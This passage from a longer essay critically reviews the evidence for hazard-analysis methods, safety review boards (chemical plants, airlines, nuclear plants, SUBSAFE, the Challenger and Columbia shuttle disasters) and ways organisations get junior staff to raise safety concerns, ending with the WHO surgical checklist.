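Companies have also published accounts of their own success with STPA, and supporters of the method often cite Google's. Mylius quotes a 2021 account by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of Google's services. Falzone and Thomas claim that finding the same defects at the start would probably have led Google to prevent at least four major incidents. If so, the analysis would have been well worth the time it took, which was less than ten months of one engineer's work.

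This is weak evidence. The incidents had already happened, and it is much easier to find the causes of an accident when you already know the outcome. The claim also assumes that managers would have acted on the findings before anything had gone wrong. Two equally good engineers might have found the same defects by studying the same services for five months without STPA, but nobody tested this. A count of four prevented incidents also means little without the number that the analysis would have missed. Thomas co-wrote the handbook and so had a reason to want the pilot to succeed, and companies rarely publish pilots that fail.

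An outage at Google in 2021 shows how persuasive such an account can be. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), an article in a magazine of the computing association USENIX, describes a program that cuts a service's allowance of computing resources when the service doesn't use all of it. The program received a false, low figure for a critical service and calculated a new allowance far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that staff could intervene, but it never alerted anyone that the cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

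An STPA analyst would ask when a command to cut the allowance is unsafe and what happens if the feedback behind it is wrong. Both are good questions, and both lead to this accident. Falzone and Sloss say that engineers had paid far more attention to the program's calculations than to the figures it received. But a reader who already knows about the false figure can't judge how likely an analyst would have been to pick it out from everything else that might have gone wrong.

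Falzone and Sloss also report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in its most complex systems, with each analysis taking weeks of engineering work, and has fixed problems before they caused an outage. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, the announcement of a talk by a Google engineer, Klein (2025) claims that his team has prevented major incidents. These analyses are more valuable than the pilot because they looked for problems before they caused an outage. But most hazards never lead to an accident, so we can't count every scenario that engineers fixed as a prevented outage. Google could estimate the number of prevented outages much better by choosing at random which services to analyse first, then comparing how often those services fail with how often the services not yet analysed do.

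### False assurance

A long list of hazards doesn't prove that the team found everything. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes FMEA studies at two hospitals, where the teams listed 378 and 184 possible failures. The researchers took these results as a sign that FMEA is highly capable of identifying all potential failures in intensive care, but they had no outside list to check this against. The length of a list is also a poor guide to the danger, because the team with 184 failures judged 42 of them unacceptable, while the team with 378 judged only 18 unacceptable.

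The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without giving them good reason to be. A manager at one of the antibiotic hospitals who saw a table of 50 failures with every action complete would have felt reassured, even though patients were still missing doses. Before the FMEA, the manager might at least have worried about what nobody had checked.

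In September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that the aircraft's existing safety case had been the best chance to catch the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared it missed that chance because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. A team with that attitude can complete every row of a HAZOP or STPA worksheet and learn very little, because no method can make a team want to find problems. Mylius cites the review as a reason to keep an STPA focused on action.

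### What would a second team add?

None of these studies included a group of equally knowledgeable people who discussed the system for the same length of time without a structured method, so they provide no direct evidence that such a method works better than an ordinary conversation among experts. There are good reasons to expect that it does, since a fixed procedure makes people consider cases they would otherwise skip, and a written record lets others see what they skipped anyway. But the hospital teams followed a fixed procedure and still overlooked missed doses.

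The case for a second team is stronger. In the hospitals, adding one raised the number of known failures by 66%, from 50 to 83. A single team that met for twice as long might have found some of the extra failures, but it seems unlikely to have found them all, because people who have agreed on a list tend to stop looking. A second method might help for a similar reason, but none of these studies had the same people apply one method and then another to the same system, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

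Shebl and colleagues suggest a cheaper improvement, giving the team incident reports and audits so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. They also see little need to score potential failures, since a team can become more interested in lowering the numbers than in protecting patients. They warn that an analysis soon goes out of date in a hospital because guidelines, equipment and junior doctors change often.

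Even a complete list of hazards prevents accidents only if people act on it, and researchers have seldom measured whether accidents become less common when they do. *Mapping Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Other Prospective Risk Analysis Approaches* reviews 14 studies of how hospitals used such methods to make moving critically ill patients safer. The reviewers caution that the studies' outcomes are not comparable and do not show that the analyses caused any improvement. In one 2013 study, the analysis led to a checklist for staff to complete before each move, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduced harm to patients.

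## What gives a safety review board the power to stop a project?

The leader of a HAZOP team can record that a reactor might burst, but usually can't stop anyone from starting it. That power has to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a senior executive at the review, or a signature the project needs before it can proceed. Chemical plants, airlines, nuclear stations and the US Navy have each arranged this differently.

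### Chemical plants

OSHA (1992), the American workplace safety regulator, issued a rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. The rule lists conditions an employer must meet before the chemicals enter the process, but it does not require a standing board. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any process that contains at least a listed quantity of one of these chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds (680 kg) of chlorine.

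The employer first compiles written information about the process, including its chemistry, its safe temperatures and pressures, and the design of its relief valves. A team then analyses the hazards using HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree or another suitable method. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and must include an employee with experience of that process and someone who knows the chosen method. The employer cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold information from the team.

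The employer must resolve the team's recommendations in good time, document how it did so, and write a schedule for completing any actions. It must keep these records for as long as the process exists, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

Before starting up a new or significantly modified plant, the employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review. The review must confirm that the construction matches the design, adequate procedures are in place, every operator has been trained, and the employer has resolved or implemented the recommendations from the hazard analysis. For smaller changes, except replacing a part with an equivalent one, the employer needs a written procedure that covers the effect on safety and who must authorise the change.

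A manager who starts the plant with untrained operators therefore breaks the law, even if every colleague agreed. But the employer appoints the team, judges whether each recommendation has been resolved, carries out the startup review, and certifies every three years that it has checked its own compliance. The rule does not require any of the people doing this work to be independent of the project, and a manager can "resolve" a recommendation by rejecting it and recording a reason.

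### Airlines

The safety management manual of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a Safety Review Board made up of senior managers and the accountable executive, who answers for safety and controls the money to pay for it (ICAO, 2018). The safety manager attends as an adviser. The board monitors whether the organisation is meeting its safety objectives, whether staff are completing safety actions on time, and whether they have the resources to do so.

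The Safety Action Group, made up of managers and front-line staff, deals with particular problems. If an airline wanted to fly to an airport with a short runway, for example, the group would assess the change, agree on measures such as extra pilot training, and make sure they were carried out. It would go to the board if the training needed more money than the group had.

The board can stop the new route because the accountable executive is a member and can cancel it. This is quick, and nobody can claim later that the person in charge didn't know. But the executive may also be the person who most wants the route.

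### Nuclear power stations

Many American nuclear plants have used two committees, one at the plant and one at company level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission detailed their duties in the model operating conditions it published around 1980. Plants have since moved many of these duties from their licences to their own quality programmes.

The plant committee consists of senior staff from departments such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection. It reviews proposed changes to equipment or procedures that affect nuclear safety and gives the plant manager a written recommendation. The manager may reject it, but the committee must then notify a vice-president and the company committee in writing within 24 hours. The company committee also audits whether the plant has corrected earlier problems, and only a minority of its quorum can be people responsible for running the plant. If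 a change raises a safety question that the regulator has not reviewed, the plant also needs the regulator's approval.

The plant committee only advises, but a manager who overrules it has to expect a call from head office the next day.

### SUBSAFE

The American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if some gets in. Sullivan explained to Congress how it works in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

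The Navy divides responsibility among three offices. The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and answers for its cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and only its engineers can approve a departure from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the work.

Each welder, fitter and inspector who works on a critical part signs a record of what they did. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and will not certify the submarine without them, however good the work was. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment. The programme manager then collects the documents on a formal checklist and presents them to a senior official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of the three can stop the process until an issue is resolved to their satisfaction.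 The official must also confirm that everyone agrees and that the group has discussed and resolved any dissent. If the official signs, the submarine can begin sea trials, and a second review follows before it can operate without restrictions.

The separation is only partial, because the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belong to the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, whose head signs the certificate after a major overhaul. Sullivan also worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to support the programme and check its work.

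#### How good is the evidence for SUBSAFE?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Sullivan told Congress that the Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the Navy had never lost a submarine that was. A 2019 report by DVIDS, a US military news service, repeats the claim.

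The average of one loss every three years exaggerates the programme's effect, because 13 of the 16 losses happened before 1945. In the 18 years before SUBSAFE the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more in the six decades since, so the improvement is still much too large to be luck. But nuclear submarines also replaced older diesel boats, and several of the early losses were collisions, which better navigation may have prevented. The Navy had no comparison fleet outside the programme.

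The record also depends on leaving out the Scorpion, which was not certified. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999), the Navy had given the submarine a reduced overhaul, and leaking valves restricted it to a depth of 300 feet, 200 feet less than the SUBSAFE limit. Sullivan says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Even so, the Navy was sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the programme began.

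We also cannot tell from the record which part of SUBSAFE matters most. The safety office became independent only in September 1985, and the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in the 22 years before that either. The Navy made the change because it was worried about the quality of the work, and reviewers soon found complacency and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. These problems are a good reason to have independent auditors, but the number of sinkings would not have revealed them.

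Even the cause of the accident that led to SUBSAFE is in some doubt. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded Thresher's engine room, but a former Navy analyst who studied underwater recordings of the sinking disputes this in *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*. If he is right, SUBSAFE could still have prevented other accidents, because the investigations also found poor specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures.

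### Seven design choices

These arrangements differ in seven ways that affect whether reviewers can stop a project, and an AI developer that sets up a board has to make the same choices.

| Choice | Chemical plant | Airline | Nuclear plant | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A new process or a change to one | Regular monitoring, or a planned change | A change that affects nuclear safety | Construction, overhaul, or work on a critical part |
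| Who takes part? | Engineers, operators and an expert in the method | Senior managers, with front-line staff in the lower group | Heads of plant departments, with a more independent company committee | Programme manager, technical authority and safety office |
| Who has to prove what? | The employer confirms that it meets fixed conditions | The manual leaves this to the organisation | The plant shows that a change stays within what the regulator has reviewed | The programme manager shows that the submarine meets requirements |
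| Do reviewers advise or decide? | The employer decides, within the law | The executive decides | They advise the plant manager | Each of the three offices can stop certification |
| Who can overrule them, and on what record? | The employer can reject a recommendation but must document it | The executive | The plant manager, with written notice to head office | The official cannot sign until they concur |
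| What happens to dissent? | The rule has no separate procedure | The manual has no separate procedure | The committee reports its disagreement in writing | The group must resolve it before certification |
| Who checks that actions are complete? | The employer, with an audit every three years | The lower group, monitored by the board | The company committee | The safety office and other auditors |

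The choices affect one another. A veto is of little use if the project manager can choose not to convene the board. A fixed trigger, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, helps only if people can't easily stay just below it, because a plant with 1,499 pounds is hardly safer. The two space shuttle disasters show how other choices can defeat a review that looks thorough on paper.

### Challenger

Before each shuttle flight, NASA held a series of readiness reviews that began with its contractors and rose through three levels of its own management. One contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. On January 27, 1986, the night before Challenger was due to launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would stiffen the rubber and make it slower to seal. They recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C),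 the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C).

Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had the power to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On a conference call the night before, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against the contractor's advice (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986). Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour, during which two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to object. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching. An O-ring joint failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

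Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. NASA had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he couldn't, although he had been trying to get the relevant test data since October. One earlier flight had also leaked gas past a seal in warm weather, which made the link with cold harder to demonstrate.

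The burden of proof can reverse a decision without any change in the evidence. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 30% chance that the cold would disable the seal. That risk would be far too high for the shuttle to fly if they had to show that the launch was safe, but too low to stop it if they had to show that the seal would fail.

The objection also never reached the people at the top. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, phoned the shuttle programme's manager at about 11:30 that night to warn that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in bad weather at sea. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he regarded as settled at his level. The next morning, another senior official heard only that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. A rule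 that dissent must appear in the launch record would have given him the chance to object, though it was easy to say afterwards that he would have taken it.

### How deviations became normal

Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup seal. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The commission found that the top two levels of management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

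The commission treated this as a failure of communication. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters mostly followed NASA's rules, and that their standard of acceptable damage had shifted over several years. Under the original design, no hot gas was supposed to reach the O-rings. When some did on an early flight, engineers investigated, found what they thought was the cause, calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew safely. When the damage was worse on a later flight, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and repeated the process. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

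The two accounts suggest different remedies. If senior managers lacked information, the remedy is to pass every waiver up to them. If Vaughan is right, they might have read the waivers and still approved them, because each came with an analysis and a history of successful flights. They would also have needed someone to compare the damage with the original design and ask whether anyone would have accepted it at the start. The explanations are compatible, and Vaughan also describes how NASA's structure kept information from people. But sending a board more waivers won't help if its members have gradually come to accept the same damage.

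Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown 24 times under its existing launch criteria. But if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.96²⁴). None of those flights had launched in weather as cold as the one he was approving.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but the flight's managers did not authorise it. On February 1 hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had spent at least as much time checking whether people had followed the proper channels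 as finding out why anyone wanted a picture.

The burden of proof was again on those who were worried. Managers wanted evidence that the pictures were necessary, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Foam had also been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The investigators judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough, and photographs might have helped it do so.

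NASA appeared to have plenty of safeguards against this. It told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. Its headquarters safety office, created after Challenger, also signed the certificate for each flight. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, told Congress that the safety organisation was "on paper, perfect" but had little behind it (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

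Much of the trouble came from how safety staff were funded and what roles they held. NASA's programmes bought safety services from its space centres, so safety staff's jobs depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors had warned about this in 1990. One division chief represented headquarters, the space centre and the shuttle programme on safety, and was also expected to assess his own work independently. The safety staff usually had less information than the engineers whose decisions they reviewed and could not do their own detailed analyses, so they could hardly have used a veto with confidence even if they had been given one.

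The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control NASA's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. An independent safety office has less power, since it can check that a manager filled in a waiver correctly but may be unable to refuse it. Under the proposal, a manager in Mulloy's position could not waive a constraint on the boosters. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation, said "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to Warwick of Flight International. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

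The investigators supported the idea by comparing NASA with three organisations that had independent technical reviewers: SUBSAFE, the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Rockets launched under the Aerospace Corporation's system failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. However, the Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets or spent different amounts on each one. The investigators also chose these organisations because they had good safety records. A fairer test would include organisations that had independent reviewers and still suffered a disaster.

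### Do boards spread the blame and slow the work?

A board can make an organisation less safe if each person assumes somebody else has checked. Challenger passed every level of readiness review, yet the commission that investigated the accident found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork. *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) quotes a complaint, made at the end of the hearings on the launch decision, that many of those involved had in effect voted "maybe". The Columbia investigators warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice. They thought NASA's detailed procedures had produced huge amounts of data and "unwarranted consensus".

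Adding reviewers also helps less if they all see the same presentation, because they all miss whatever the slides omit, just as a fault in the shared circuit would disable both trips on the imaginary reactor. A board needs at least one member who can examine the underlying data and order new tests.

SUBSAFE's designers dealt with the problem of blame by requiring individuals to sign. A named worker vouches for each weld, a named engineer approves each departure from the requirements, and a single official certifies the submarine. Other offices can stop that official, but they do not co-sign. In the Navy's reactor programme, if nobody offers a minority opinion, managers are responsible for examining the decision critically themselves. This helps when people keep their doubts to themselves, but it can't replace their knowledge.

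Safety reviews delay projects, and a board that reviews everything will soon have little time for anything important. Organisations can limit the delay by keeping the scope of review narrow. SUBSAFE does not cover fires, weapons or whether the submarine will complete its mission, and chemical plants can replace a broken valve with an identical one without a formal change review. Reviewers can also start early, as the Aerospace Corporation does when it follows a rocket from its first design requirements, so that serious objections don't first come up just before launch.

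A meaningful review requires some delay. During the submarine Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic test to inspect its brazed pipe joints, but only as many as it could without delaying the vessel. It tested 145 of about 3,000 joints before Thresher went to sea, and 14% of those were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard.

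## How do safety-critical industries get junior staff to speak up?

A review board can act only on concerns that reach it, and the person who first notices a danger is often junior. On an airliner, the first officer's job includes watching for the captain's mistakes and pointing them out. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an idea of how often this check fails. It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions.

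The investigators identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70 failures. In 65 of the 70, the colleague's error had caused the accident or contributed to it. In one accident, the captain didn't work out how far the aircraft could fly on its remaining fuel, and the first officer didn't voice his concern in time.

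Crews left 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%), such as a skipped checklist, unchallenged, compared with 28 of 51 poor tactical decisions (55%). The most common of these decisions was to continue an unstable approach instead of climbing away for another attempt. The NTSB suggests that a forgotten switch leaves little to argue about, whereas questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority. It is also hard to know when to object to something the captain has not done, because the captain may be about to do it.

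The investigators could not tell from the records whether the 54 first officers had noticed the error and kept quiet or had never noticed it, so the study doesn't show that they were too timid to speak. More than half were in their first year in the job, which could explain either. The study also left out every flight on which a first officer spoke up and the crew landed safely, so it can't show what share of captains' mistakes first officers catch.

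### Crew resource management

The airlines' main remedy is crew resource management (CRM), training in how a crew shares information, divides up work and makes decisions. Under the American guidance that the NTSB endorsed, crews learn the ideas in a classroom, then practise them together in a flight simulator and watch themselves on video. Instructors and managers should then reinforce the lessons in daily work. According to the guidance, pilots' attitudes tend to revert without regular practice.

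Crews practise graded assertion, which means starting politely and becoming more forceful if nothing changes. Suppose an aircraft is coming in to land too fast. The first officer might begin by remarking that the speed looks high. If the captain carries on, the first officer says that they are 20 knots too fast and could run off the end of the runway. If that doesn't work, the first officer proposes climbing away and trying again, and finally either tells the captain to do so or takes the controls.

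Under the two-challenge rule, a first officer who has challenged the captain twice without a proper response assumes that the captain is incapacitated and takes over. Hospitals use a milder version, in which a nurse who has raised a concern twice without an answer takes it to someone more senior. Junior staff then don't have to decide under pressure how hard to insist. The rule also makes a second challenge less insulting, since everyone knows the procedure requires it.

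Challenging a captain is hard to practise in a simulator, because a competent captain may fly the whole session without a mistake. The NTSB proposed that the pilot flying should sometimes make a mistake on purpose. It accepted that this might teach bad habits, but thought the practice was worth the risk. It also wanted captains to practise receiving challenges. Graded assertion and the two-challenge rule don't help a first officer who hasn't noticed anything wrong, so airlines also have to teach pilots what to watch for.

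### Does the training prevent accidents?

Researchers usually judge crew resource management (CRM) training at four levels: whether trainees like it, whether they learn from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation has fewer accidents. There is good evidence that trainees like it, but the evidence that it reduces accidents is poor.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. A follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and the offshore oil industry, and found mixed results for learning and behaviour. Neither review could establish whether the training had made anyone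 safer. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) found only 16 studies good enough to combine statistically, and these measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

Airlines could have gathered more evidence themselves. In a survey that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority presented in 2001, 60% of companies asked trainees what they thought of the course, mostly informally, and only 21% checked whether attitudes had changed (CAA, 2001).

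The US Navy has better records than most airlines. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, collected 51,570 survey responses from naval aviators, and 83% agreed that the training was helping to improve performance and safety. But about 85% of answers across the whole survey were equally positive, so the aviators may just have been in the habit of agreeing.

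The researchers also examined 238 serious mishaps involving the Navy's helicopters and tactical jets between 1997 and 2007. Each killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or caused more than a million dollars of damage. The mishap rate did not change significantly over the 11 years. About 69% of the mishaps involved a failure of the kind CRM is meant to prevent, compared with 56% in an earlier study of 1990 to 1996.

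These results don't show that the training failed. The Navy introduced it in the late 1980s, requires it for every aviator and last overhauled it in 1999. The study therefore had no untrained group for comparison, and there was little reason to expect the rate to change. The Navy had about 22 such mishaps a year, and chance alone would typically shift that number by four or five, enough to hide a modest improvement. The larger share of crew failures is also hard to interpret, since mechanical failures may have become rarer or investigators may have become quicker to blame the crew. An earlier review of 27 studies of military training concluded that CRM had reduced mishaps.

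### Psychological safety

Training can teach people what to say, but they may still expect to suffer for saying it. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came across this problem while studying drug errors in hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper on eight units in two hospitals, where trained investigators counted errors for six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson expected units with better leaders to make fewer errors, but the counts were higher in units where staff thought well of the nurse manager's coaching, with a correlation of 0.74.

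Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Two further findings support this explanation. When she counted only errors reported voluntarily, the correlation with coaching was 0.79, but it fell to 0.41 or less for errors that investigators had also found in the charts. Another researcher, who had not seen the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error counts, except for one unit.

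In the stricter units, managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" (*Secret Errors Kill*, Harvard Magazine, 2001). In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Because units in the same hospital differed so much, Edmondson thinks small groups and their immediate managers matter more than the culture of the whole organisation. A hospital's average score could therefore hide a unit where nobody dares to report anything.

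Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson accepts that the study cannot separate the errors nurses made from the errors anyone detected. The open units may have made fewer errors, or just as many. Even so, her result suggests that managers who reward low error counts may be rewarding the units that hide the most errors. The advice to give hazard-analysis teams an organisation's incident reports has a similar problem, since the reports will be least complete where staff are most afraid.

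Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a shared belief in a team that raising a doubt or admitting a mistake will not bring punishment. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety does not mean that colleagues are always nice to one another. In slides published by Boston University (2023), Edmondson writes that it is neither freedom from conflict nor permission to slack off. A close-knit team may have little of it if members avoid disagreeing with their friends.

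Status also affects how safe staff feel speaking up. In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies. Doctors reported the most psychological safety, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. Outside hospitals, a NASA engineer explained that he hadn't spoken up about the space shuttle Columbia because he was "too low down" (University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations*).

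Leaders can apparently help. In the survey of the 23 units, staff felt psychologically safer and took a greater part in improving care where leaders invited and appreciated their contributions. Carnegie Mellon University describes a later study of intensive care staff with a similar result. Helpful habits included asking for opinions, explaining decisions and admitting uncertainty. Staff under more strain felt less psychologically safe, which suggests that people may be least willing to object when a deadline is close.

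All of this research shows associations, and most of it relies on what staff say about their own teams. A nurse who is happy at work may give the manager and the team high marks for everything. Teams may also come to feel safe because they already learn well. None of these studies measured whether inviting junior staff to speak saved patients' lives.

### The right to stop work

Some organisations give all workers, including junior staff, stop-work authority, a formal right to halt any task they believe is unsafe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority on April 20, 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent a blowout that killed 11 people.

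That evening the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew discussed the reading, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on. A worker who believes such an explanation sees no reason to stop work. Fear may also have played a part. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, cites a survey of the rig's crew from the month before, in which 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

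The line-stop cord in Toyota's car factories makes objecting much easier. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, and a team leader comes over to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, and workers pull the cord often enough that doing so seems ordinary. One person's objection is a much bigger event on an oil rig that costs about a million dollars a day to run. The cord is mainly meant to prevent defects in cars, so its success is weak evidence that a similar rule would prevent deaths elsewhere.

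An organisation could borrow the part of Toyota's system that makes it easy to object. A worker's first signal would bring someone to help within minutes, and work would stop automatically if the two of them couldn't settle the question. Workers could then signal when they only had a doubt, whereas someone who has to stop a whole rig is likely to want proof first.

### Written dissent and protected reports

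An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thinks a decision is unsafe can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that took no part in the decision examines the objection, and the engineer can propose candidates for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the engineer can appeal to a more senior official. The process takes weeks, which would be far too slow for a first officer on a bad approach, but someone has to answer the objection in writing even if the engineer loses.

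Staff may also need to report their own mistakes, and fear of punishment can discourage them. *The Role of Psychological Safety* (2023) describes how one hospital leader, Morath, introduced a policy of "blameless reporting" and invited confidential reports of risks and failures. As staff began to feel safe talking, she led as many as 18 focus groups to hear more.

Many airlines and hospitals aim for a just culture, in which the response depends on what the person did, because a promise never to blame anyone is difficult to keep when some people do behave recklessly. Managers support someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who took a shortcut without appreciating the risk, and discipline someone who knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Deciding which of these happened is difficult because managers often have to do it after someone has been hurt, when a shortcut that everyone took for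 years can look reckless.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages people to speak up partly by keeping their reports away from the regulator. In 1974 an airliner's crew descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident a few weeks before, but had no way to warn pilots at other companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports of near misses itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and removes the names before anyone else sees them.

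Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and the pilot's first in five years. Crimes and accidents are excluded. Pilots therefore have a personal incentive to report mistakes quickly, and the FAA can still punish the worst behaviour. The immunity covers only the FAA's penalties and, unlike legal privilege, does not keep a report out of a lawsuit.

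Researchers can learn from the reports how mistakes happen. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues used them in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* to study the same weakness the NTSB had found in its 37 accidents. Researchers cannot tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to send. An increase in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust NASA.

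### Boeing's reporting channel

Boeing had a reporting channel too, called Speak Up. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture. The FAA appointed an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed over 250 people and published its report in February 2024.

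The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. Employees doubted that Speak Up would keep their names secret, and many preferred to take a concern to their own manager. That works well with a good manager, but employees need a separate channel when their manager doesn't handle concerns well. Staff were also unsure which of the company's reporting systems to use.

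The panel was particularly concerned about Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had helped, but it saw remaining opportunities for retaliation through decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem before the Columbia accident, when their jobs depended on the programmes they were checking. Promising confidentiality protects staff much less when the people who might resent their reports also set their pay.

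### What has reduced deaths?

The best-known evidence that better communication saves lives comes from surgery. Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm basic facts such as the patient's identity, but everyone also gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention any concerns. A nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to speak again when something goes wrong.

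In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%.

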